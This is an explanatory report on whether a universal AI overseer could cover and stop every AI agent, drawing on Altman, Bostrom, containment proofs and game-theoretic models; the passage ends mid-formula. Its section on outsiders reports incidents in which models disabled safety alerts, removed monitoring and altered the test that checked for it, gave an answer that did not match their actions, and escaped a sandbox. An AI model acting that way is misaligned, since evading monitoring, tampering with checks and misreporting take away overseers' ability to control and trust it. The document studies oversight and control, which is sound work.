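# A universal AI overseer: whether it could reach every agent, whether it could be limited, and what follows when some agents stay outside

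## What a universal AI overseer would be

A universal AI overseer is a single system or institution that would monitor every AI agent in the world and could stop any of them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, acting through tools or other systems with little human direction. For example, a program that repairs a company's software overnight is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next is not. No universal overseer exists today, but some writers on catastrophic AI risk hold that safety will eventually require one, whether an AI, a state or an international body runs it.

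### Altman's three endings

In mid-October 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described to his staff three ways the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might end. The public account of the talk comes from The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, published on 19 October, which relies on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, so the wording is secondhand. The talk was not a formal statement of OpenAI's strategy.

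Altman favoured an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that monitors the use of nuclear energy. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), the inspectorate would audit the most powerful AI systems before release and monitor the world's use of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. He also described a merger of the leading laboratories, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had once suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The laboratories would combine, or send their most advanced work through one organisation, which would supply models to the participating countries.

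In the ending that Altman rejected, one developer reaches self-improving AI before anyone else, grows overwhelmingly rich from it, and uses the wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI systems. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* explains the melting as cutting rivals off from computing power.

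Altman named this ending the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the name is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. As Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) points out, Yudkowsky used burning all GPUs in a 2022 essay as an example of how drastic an act it would take to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. He said in the same essay that he did not advocate it, partly because an AI able to find and destroy the world's GPUs would be very hard to control. Altman also has a stake in the debate. Inc. Russia reports that some employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and that Altman said at the same meeting that OpenAI must not give ground to its rivals. OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to promote.

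None of these endings quite matches the definition of a universal overseer. Altman and two colleagues had already proposed an inspectorate in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), but they limited its authority to projects above a threshold of capability or compute. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need neither a licence nor an audit. A merged laboratory would govern its own models but have no authority over developers who stayed out of the merger. The single dominant developer comes closest. If nobody else can get chips, every advanced agent runs on that developer's hardware, and the developer can switch off any of them. This ending, which Altman called terrible, therefore has the greatest coverage, meaning the share of agents, or of the compute they run on, that an overseer can observe and stop.

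Present arrangements fall far short of this. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also concedes that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, information that a universal overseer would have. The United States government relied in October on voluntary checks of new models before release, according to Inc.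 Russia.

### Oversight and control

Under the definition, an overseer must do more than watch. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards often conflate. Control is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. The limits engineers build into a fuel injector pump are control, since the pump works too fast for anyone to supervise it, while a register of accidents is oversight. Anomaly detection combines the two, because software alerts a person to something odd and the person then uses some control to intervene. Manheim and Homewood conclude from such cases that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires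 control.

A worldwide register of AI accidents could cover every agent on Earth without being able to stop any of them. Under this scheme, an inspectorate's order to halt a model is still governance. It becomes control when somebody cuts the power or revokes the agent's access, and if that person works for the company under inspection, the inspectorate depends on the company to comply. Huxiu observes that Altman's reported remarks do not settle whether his inspectorate could hold back a release or enter a laboratory. Without such powers, it could gather information and criticize, but not intervene. A universal overseer, as defined here, must exercise both oversight and control.

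Control requires either limits set in advance or a judge who can decide on the spot what to allow. In engineering control theory, the designer must also know the system and receive enough feedback from it. Manheim and Homewood argue that, at least with present methods, nobody can design controls that reliably limit failures where the context changes or the range of possible actions is unbounded. General-purpose agents operate in conditions close to these. Oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure. People cannot judge on the spot what millions of agents do at machine speed, which is one reason to give much of the work to another AI, but this raises the question of who supervises that AI.

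### When an overseer becomes a singleton

Discussions of a single overseer often borrow the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

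The definition leaves open who or what makes the decisions. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also gives an example with no ruler, in which a moral code tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow the code and can tell who else does, the remaining agents may do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone obeys it. If it prescribes enough, society as a whole then pursues common goals in a coordinated way. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race in which each side would prefer to stop but none dares to stop alone.

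A singleton can also be inconspicuous. Bostrom imagines a machine that acts merely as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" and is almost undetectable in daily life. This closely resembles a universal AI overseer, but an overseer can have much less power than a singleton. For example, a treaty agency could have a shut-off switch in every large data centre but govern only AI agents. It would levy no taxes and hold no territory, governments would still dispute trade and borders, and enough of them could vote to dissolve it. Such an agency would have neither of the powers in Bostrom's definition.

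Whether the agency could stay that small depends on what it takes to stop an agent. As long as capable agents need large data centres, the agency has to deal only with the people who run data centres. But if capable agents could run on a home computer, or if a nuclear-armed state refused inspection and ran its own, the agency would need the power to search homes and overrule states to be able to stop any agent. It would need power over everyone who might run an agent, which means more or less everyone, and that would make it a singleton, however it was officially described. In 2023, Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. They meant this as a reason to build superintelligence carefully instead of trying to prevent it, but an overseer that had to find every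 unauthorised agent would face the same difficulty.

An overseer could also become a singleton without searching people's homes. If agents come to do most of the work of banks, ministries and armies, an overseer that can stop any agent can stop those institutions too. It can also stop any agents its opponents send to disable it, so it already has much of the self-protection in Bostrom's definition. Some proposals start out near the border between overseer and singleton. One is the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which would be a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that holds back more dangerous AI.

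### Two senses of containment

"Containment" can mean two things when applied to a universal overseer. Containment *by* the overseer is its success in keeping all agents within its rules, while containment *of* the overseer means limits on its own scope, power and duration that hold in practice. Either could exist without the other. For example, a treaty agency with a small budget and a five-year mandate might be easy to keep in check but useless against a hidden agent.

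Giving the overseer more power to contain other agents can make the overseer itself harder to contain. Suppose the overseer is an agency that can shut down AI agents, and it discovers that some have moved to small rented servers. Its members grant it the right to read network traffic everywhere. Other agents then turn up on private machines, so the members agree that every new chip must carry a remote shut-off, and the agency holds the keys. Each step has a good reason and brings more agents within the agency's reach. A few years later, a parliament decides that the agency has become too powerful and votes to cut its mandate, but the agency's directors refuse to accept the cut. By then, the agency can disable the chips in the parliament's own computers, and in those of the courts, the newspapers and the police. Anyone who built a system that could resist the agency would be running the kind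 of uncontrolled agent that the agency exists to stop.

In the extreme case, the ending Altman rejects, one developer has cut off everyone else's chips and has no rival agents left to contain. Huxiu asks who could supervise such a company, even if it claimed to act for safety. Bostrom gives a more general reason for worry. When one state among many goes wrong, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and happier societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no such outside correctives. Altman and Brockman made a similar point about companies in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where they wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Merging laboratories would remove much of that protection, and a single dominant developer would remove all of it.

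The two kinds of containment tend strongly to conflict, but no one has shown that they must. Bostrom allows that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself as a safeguard. An overseer might also have a long reach but very narrow power, for instance if it could pause an agent for a day but needed the consent of several independent parties for anything longer. The conflict is probably strongest where the overseer is a highly capable AI. According to NDTV Profit's summary, OpenAI's November post warns that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what people intend, could slip beyond human control if it became smart enough.

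### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider is an agent, firm or state that the overseer does not cover. Partial exit means that the overseer covers most agents but some outsiders remain. The overseer's options for dealing with an outsider depend on how it became one.

Some outsiders are agents that slip out of supervision while their operators still follow the rules. This has already happened on a small scale within a single company. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Huxiu describes two incidents from October. On 3 October, while helping researchers repair an internal evaluation process, GPT-6.1 Sol interpreted an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, so broadly that it turned off automatic safety alerts.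 Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring connections from a program it was editing and altered the test that checked for them. When a user asked about this, its answer did not match what it had done. OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating and has no satisfactory explanation for them, so they are poor evidence that the models intended to escape, but they do show that an agent can drop out of view during ordinary work. Altman expects to disclose more cases of models acting without permission, though none as severe as those already public, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*. In incidents like these, the overseer at least knows whom to contact, because the agent ran at a known company that wanted it back under supervision.

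A firm or state that never joins is a harder case, because its agents may work as their owner wishes. Inc. Russia notes that Altman's inspectorate would depend on the cooperation of the countries that build the most advanced models, including China. If one of them declined, better monitoring software would not bring its agents under coverage. The remaining members would have to persuade, pay or pressure it to join, or accept that it stays outside.

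A state that withdraws has advantages over one that never joined. Under the merger that Altman described, a member country would receive advanced models from the common organisation and might keep copies after leaving. It would also know what the inspectors look for and how quickly they respond, and it would have been in good standing while it was a member. A government with doubts about the overseer therefore has a reason to join first, collect the benefits and leave later.

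## The argument that one overseer must cover every agent

A handful of outsiders would matter little if the worst that any of them could do were small. The case for covering every agent therefore depends on how much harm one actor could do with AI, and it has five premises:

1. Some AI capability will let a single actor cause a catastrophe.
2. That capability will spread to many holders.
3. Among many holders, at least one will use it or lose control of it.
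4. Defence and deterrence will not be enough to stop the harm.
5. Only an authority with complete coverage can prevent it.

No single writer defends all five premises in this form. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) supplies the structure, but it is about dangerous technology in general. The essayists Seth Herd and Michael Nielsen give reasons to think AI fits that structure. Each premise depends on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent. That may be enough to act on when billions of lives are at stake, but it falls far short of showing that the world needs an overseer.

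### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because other physicists would have found it too. A government could have closed the physics departments, but it could not have collected every piece of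 glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, people lose many cities and then live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual",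 would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the damage comes about:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with rare motives suffice | Preventive policing in every country |
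| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors, usually states, gain by using a destructive technology | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many actors gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter) | People go ahead with a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden risk | More caution, if less cautious people do not follow |

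AI could create more than one of these types of vulnerability. An agent that helps anyone design a weapon would create a Type 1 vulnerability. A race to build superintelligence could create a Type 2a vulnerability, and Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The five premises describe Type 1 most closely, but they also cover states, since the actor that causes the catastrophe can be a state.

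### A catastrophe within one actor's reach

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

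Nielsen, a scientist and writer, uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. He worries that superintelligent AI would find such recipes much sooner than people would, and give them to people who could never have found them alone. His example of such people is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and according to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its members had the will and some of the means but not enough competence, which Nielsen fears AI will supply.

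Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Even if one does, its user would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to turn the design into a weapon. Nielsen accepts that the case rests partly on toy models, and compares it with climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists with different simple models reached opposite conclusions about warming. One reply is that if agents come to run power grids, factories and robots, an actor who controls enough of them could do terrible harm with ordinary machinery. Still, these arguments support only the claim that AI *may* put a catastrophe within one actor's reach, not the stronger claim that it will.

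### Why solving alignment would not stop the spread

Herd, who writes about alignment, argues that much of the danger from AI would remain after alignment was solved, even though an AI that reliably obeyed its owner could not run amok. He expects developers to build AI that follows instructions before they build AI with good values of its own, because obedience is probably easier to achieve and lets the owner correct mistakes along the way. The people in charge of AI projects also tend to like power, and they prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. The first AIs able to improve themselves will therefore probably obey particular people.

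Herd doubts that the owner of the first such AI would stop others from building their own. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owner will have no miraculous weapon and would have to sabotage rival projects through their software, then watch the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or provoke a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. Self-improving AI would then spread to more and more owners, until one of them told his AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would do better by cooperating. This version has only one round and a growing number of players. Even an owner with no wish to rule might strike first, fearing that someone else would.

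Readers of Herd's essay pointed out a tension in this argument. If striking first wins, the first owner could have struck and kept the technology from spreading. If a strike is too hard for the first owner, it is unclear why it would be decisive later. The reply is that a strike can be feasible but so bloody that a decent owner puts it off, leaving it to a more ruthless one. That is possible, but it makes the argument depend on the character of a few early owners as well as on the technology.

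Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about knowledge. In his view, the main danger is the power that AI confers, whether people or runaway machines use it. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that is very good at finding useful truths will also come close to dangerous ones. Developers can train it to refuse some requests, but armies and many open-source groups will want to set different limits. Refusals are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks alignment research can do harm, because it makes advanced AI easier to sell and so speeds its spread.

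Governments could slow the spread by limiting access to the hardware. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and the blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, describes such measures as ordinary enforcement, not a global surveillance state. If dangerous AI continues to need scarce chips, the number of holders could stay low for a long time. Bostrom agrees that restrictions help while a technology still requires special equipment, and that a delay of a few years would give governments time to prepare. But restrictions stop helping once the ingredients are everywhere, as glass and batteries were in his story. This premise therefore depends on how long the scarcity lasts, and a government that can prolong it has less need of a universal overseer in the meantime.

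### One among many

The argument that many holders make at least one catastrophe likely is mostly arithmetic. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the yearly chance is about 0.9 per cent with nine holders and about 63 per cent with a thousand.

Bostrom gives reasons to think that *p* is not zero. However cruel or self-defeating an act is, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people today. A holder can also cause a catastrophe without wanting to. The incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, when models disabled safety monitoring, required no malice.

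But the holders of a dangerous technology are not a random sample of humanity. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Herd thinks the world could survive, though not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences. Governments could also screen people before giving them access, as a laboratory checks applicants. Bostrom thinks screening would help in a technology's early years but much less after it had spread. He estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and in many of these cases half as many people with such motives would still be far more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

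### The limits of defence and deterrence

Deterrence depends on a threat of punishment that the attacker fears. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles on submarines that an enemy could not expect to destroy in a first attack, so neither could strike without suffering retaliation. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have survived more or less intact, and each side's fear of the other could have started a war neither wanted. Herd expects AI to give attackers a similar advantage. A person who does not mind dying is harder still to deter, even if the police are certain to catch him.

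Some strategists want to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI through a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. According to thezvi, the world may be able to hold off from building superintelligence if states can detect and deter one another's attempts. This could work against a government with large data centres to lose, but it would do little against a small hidden project and nothing against someone who wants a catastrophe.

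Herd's readers doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. One also suggested that deterrence might grow stronger with more holders, by giving everyone else a reason to unite against an aggressor. Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best objection is a broader one, that people usually deal with dangerous technologies as problems appear, as they did when the Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and that they will have AI to help them. He replies that institutions may not have time to adapt. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert and one of President Truman's most senior military advisers, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Bostrom adds that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build.

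Defensive technology might still hold off the attackers, and the argument would then fail. This seems the most uncertain premise, because it depends on the balance between attack and defence in technologies that do not exist yet.

### Why Bostrom pairs policing with global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could stop developing technology, but he thinks a complete halt would itself be a catastrophe. They could try to change everyone's motives, but for some Type 1 vulnerabilities this would work only if no one at all wanted the destruction. The other two options are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

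Bostrom wants both policing and enforceable treaties because neither can replace the other. Police are needed to intercept a lone attacker who is preparing a weapon, and treaties are needed to restrain governments from launching a first strike, which their own police cannot stop. If one person can make a pathogen that kills billions, every state has to police its territory, and some will refuse. Bostrom gives the example of a state that grants its citizens a constitutional right to privacy. Even if it were otherwise well governed, it would expose the whole world to the risk, and in his view other states would have grounds for complaint.

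To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer reviews anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. In 2019 he calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He offers it as an example of intensive surveillance and does not say that the world should build it.

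Goertzel's AI Nanny would itself be superintelligent and therefore hard to control, so in *Narrow AI Nanny* Alexey Turchin proposes a global surveillance state that relies on narrow AI, meaning AI that is good at a limited range of tasks. This "AI police" would predict what terrorists and other dangerous people were going to do and stop them in advance. Turchin says China already uses a similar but more limited system against ordinary crime. He expects the worldwide version to begin with the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower, which would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states and then watch everyone who might create unauthorised general AI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities.

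A narrow system would probably be easier to control than a superintelligence, but under this plan one country's intelligence services would direct it. The first step is also the kind of bid for dominance that Bostrom's other states would fear. The plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it could cause one, because those states might attack if they learned of the first step before it succeeded.

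The word "only" in the fifth premise may also be too strong. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, such as monitoring staff in certain biological laboratories, or having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it. He thinks these would protect against some black balls but not all. He argues for near-total policing as a way to get *general* protection, including against inventions nobody has thought of yet.

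### When one AI would dominate the rest

Another way to test whether a single authority is necessary is to ask what powerful AIs would do without one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. They assume that at least two AIs with general abilities seek power, and that the first will want to disable the other before it becomes a threat. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: how long the first AI needs to prepare an attack, how far the second lags behind it, and how long the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

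attack time < lag time + defence time.

The time an AI takes to become powerful does not affect the result, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both AIs. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and the first AI is almost certain to win. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the first AI's chance of winning falls to about 0.3 per cent. They suspect that the conditions favour the attacker. Research on cybersecurity suggests that attack is easier than defence when both sides invest little, though the balance may shift as they invest more.

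They then let the AIs choose. If *p* is the chance of success, an AI attacks when

*p* × value of winning + (1 − *p*) × value of failing > value of not attacking.

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack were worth 50, it would attack at any chance above 20 per cent. Penalties for failed attacks therefore make peace more likely. Doubt about who is ahead does too, since an AI that may be behind has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals also makes peace more likely, because the attacker has to defeat all of them.

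Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several AIs would be safer for people than one. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI will be friendly one time in ten. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be friendly, and people could form alliances with them. But several AIs could be more dangerous than one if they fought long wars in which people were the civilian casualties. They would also be extremely dangerous in Bostrom's worst case, where any one of them could kill billions, because about nine-tenths would be unfriendly.

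Several assumptions in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model favour a stable balance. One is that a completed defence works against every future attack, which is not true of any known defence against a pandemic. Other assumptions favour conflict, such as that the AIs meet only once and cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also leave out the possibility that people build a system to detect and disable dangerous AIs, which is roughly what a universal overseer would be. They regard the feasibility of such a system as an open question and note that dangerous AIs would be harder to detect and disable if there were more AI projects. Their model does give conditions under which powerful AIs could hold one another off with no authority above them.

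### When rival states would pause by choice

States might also restrain themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two rival states would each stop racing towards superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which makes it faster but carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins. A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control, both suffer a loss of *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. When technological uncertainty, *σ*, is low, even a small lead nearly settles who wins.

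Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85 here), *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* the boost from racing, and *q* the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is still best if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*ᴮ − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two equally capable states, *q* is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

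| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Both pausing is stable from *C* ≈ | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from *C* ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even without trusting each other. Between those values, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. A smaller prize for winning and more uncertainty about the technology both make a pause easier to sustain.

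It is harder to get both states to pause when one is ahead. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4, but the rival joins it only when *C* reaches about 3.6. At *C* = 2, the leader pauses and the rival races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and in this report's terms the rival is an outsider.

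Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence is indirect, since none of it measures how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The moratorium they model is also rather mild. Even when both states pause, one eventually wins the race safely, so the result supports waiting until superintelligence is safe more than giving it up for good.

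Within these limits, the model is a counterexample to the claim that only an overseer could prevent a catastrophe. Two states that fear losing control enough would hold back without being forced. They might still need inspectors to confirm that the other had paused, but inspecting two governments is a much smaller job than covering every agent. The counterexample weakens as the number of actors grows, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a pause harder to sustain. It does not apply to someone in the apocalyptic residual, who counts the catastrophe as a gain.

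### What follows if every premise holds

If all five premises are true, the world needs an authority that can prevent, everywhere and almost without fail, the acts by which one actor could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom argues only for the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle international disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation. His argument does not justify letting the same authority decide how agents trade, what they write or whom they work for. An overseer could block an agent from helping to build a pathogen and leave its other work alone.

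The more harm one act can do, the more complete prevention must be. If a single release could kill billions, the overseer must not miss even one agent. If each attack could destroy part of a city, an overseer that stopped nearly all of them might keep civilisation going, although each failure would be terrible. For slow, cumulative harms such as pollution, Bostrom accepts that prevention may miss a few offenders.

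The argument requires that the whole arrangement cover every agent, but it leaves open who runs the parts, so the authority could consist of several machines or organisations. National systems could each cover their own territory, with an international body to deal with states that refused. The argument also allows for a single dominant superpower, though Bostrom acknowledges that the means might not be fully legitimate.

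An overseer that forbids only a few acts might still have to inspect millions of harmless agents to find a dangerous one, just as the High-tech Panopticon would film people cooking dinner to catch the one person making a weapon. Bostrom suggests that technical design could reduce the intrusion, for example by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate and by showing officials only the information they needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building such a system, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

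## Whether every agent can be brought under oversight

Unlike Bostrom, some computer scientists believe that a universal overseer faces a fundamental barrier, because nothing could determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. An overseer that overcame this barrier would still have to find agents before it could stop them, and keep finding them as better methods allowed them to run on less hardware.

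### The proof that no test catches every harmful program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

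Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

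1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program will harm people. An overseer could use it to block the harmful programs and let the others run.
2. Take any program T. Build a second program, HaltHarm, that first runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anything outside, and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful act only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
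4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops, and since T could be any program, Harm solves the halting problem.
5. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can let such a machine act whenever it is harmless and stop it whenever it is not.

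*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026, preprint) gives a simple example of a program whose safety is undecided. The program checks even numbers one after another and does something forbidden if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two prime numbers. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but no one has proved or refuted it. Pérez-Acle tested every even number up to about two million and found no exception, but this doesn't settle whether the program is safe.

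Watching a program will therefore expose a violation when it happens, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) make the same point about security testing, using a 2026 case in which a leading developer's own agents reached outside systems without authorisation. The claim that a program has no weakness covers every possible attack, so no finite list of failed attacks can establish it. A very capable AI could choose better tests and find more of the weaknesses that exist, but Kang and Kim prove that any automated search that gives up after a set number of attempts will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs.

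### Refusing what cannot be verified

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that developers could build a superintelligence that does not run arbitrary programs.

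Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They doubt it could work for a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty. Such a machine would need powerful sensors and an open-ended view of the world. CSER replies that even these problems are not arbitrary, though it concedes that a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice.

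CSER's reply is more useful to a developer than to an overseer. A developer can choose to write programs that are easy to verify, but an overseer has to judge programs written by strangers, some of whom may want to fool it. The overseer can still choose which kind of mistake to make. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that never admits a harmful program, since a checker could simply refuse everything. An overseer could admit the programs it can verify and refuse the rest, though some of those it refused would have been harmless.

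Pérez-Acle states the condition exactly. Let *O* be the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, *P* all the safe programs, and *A* the programs it actually admits. It does its job if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

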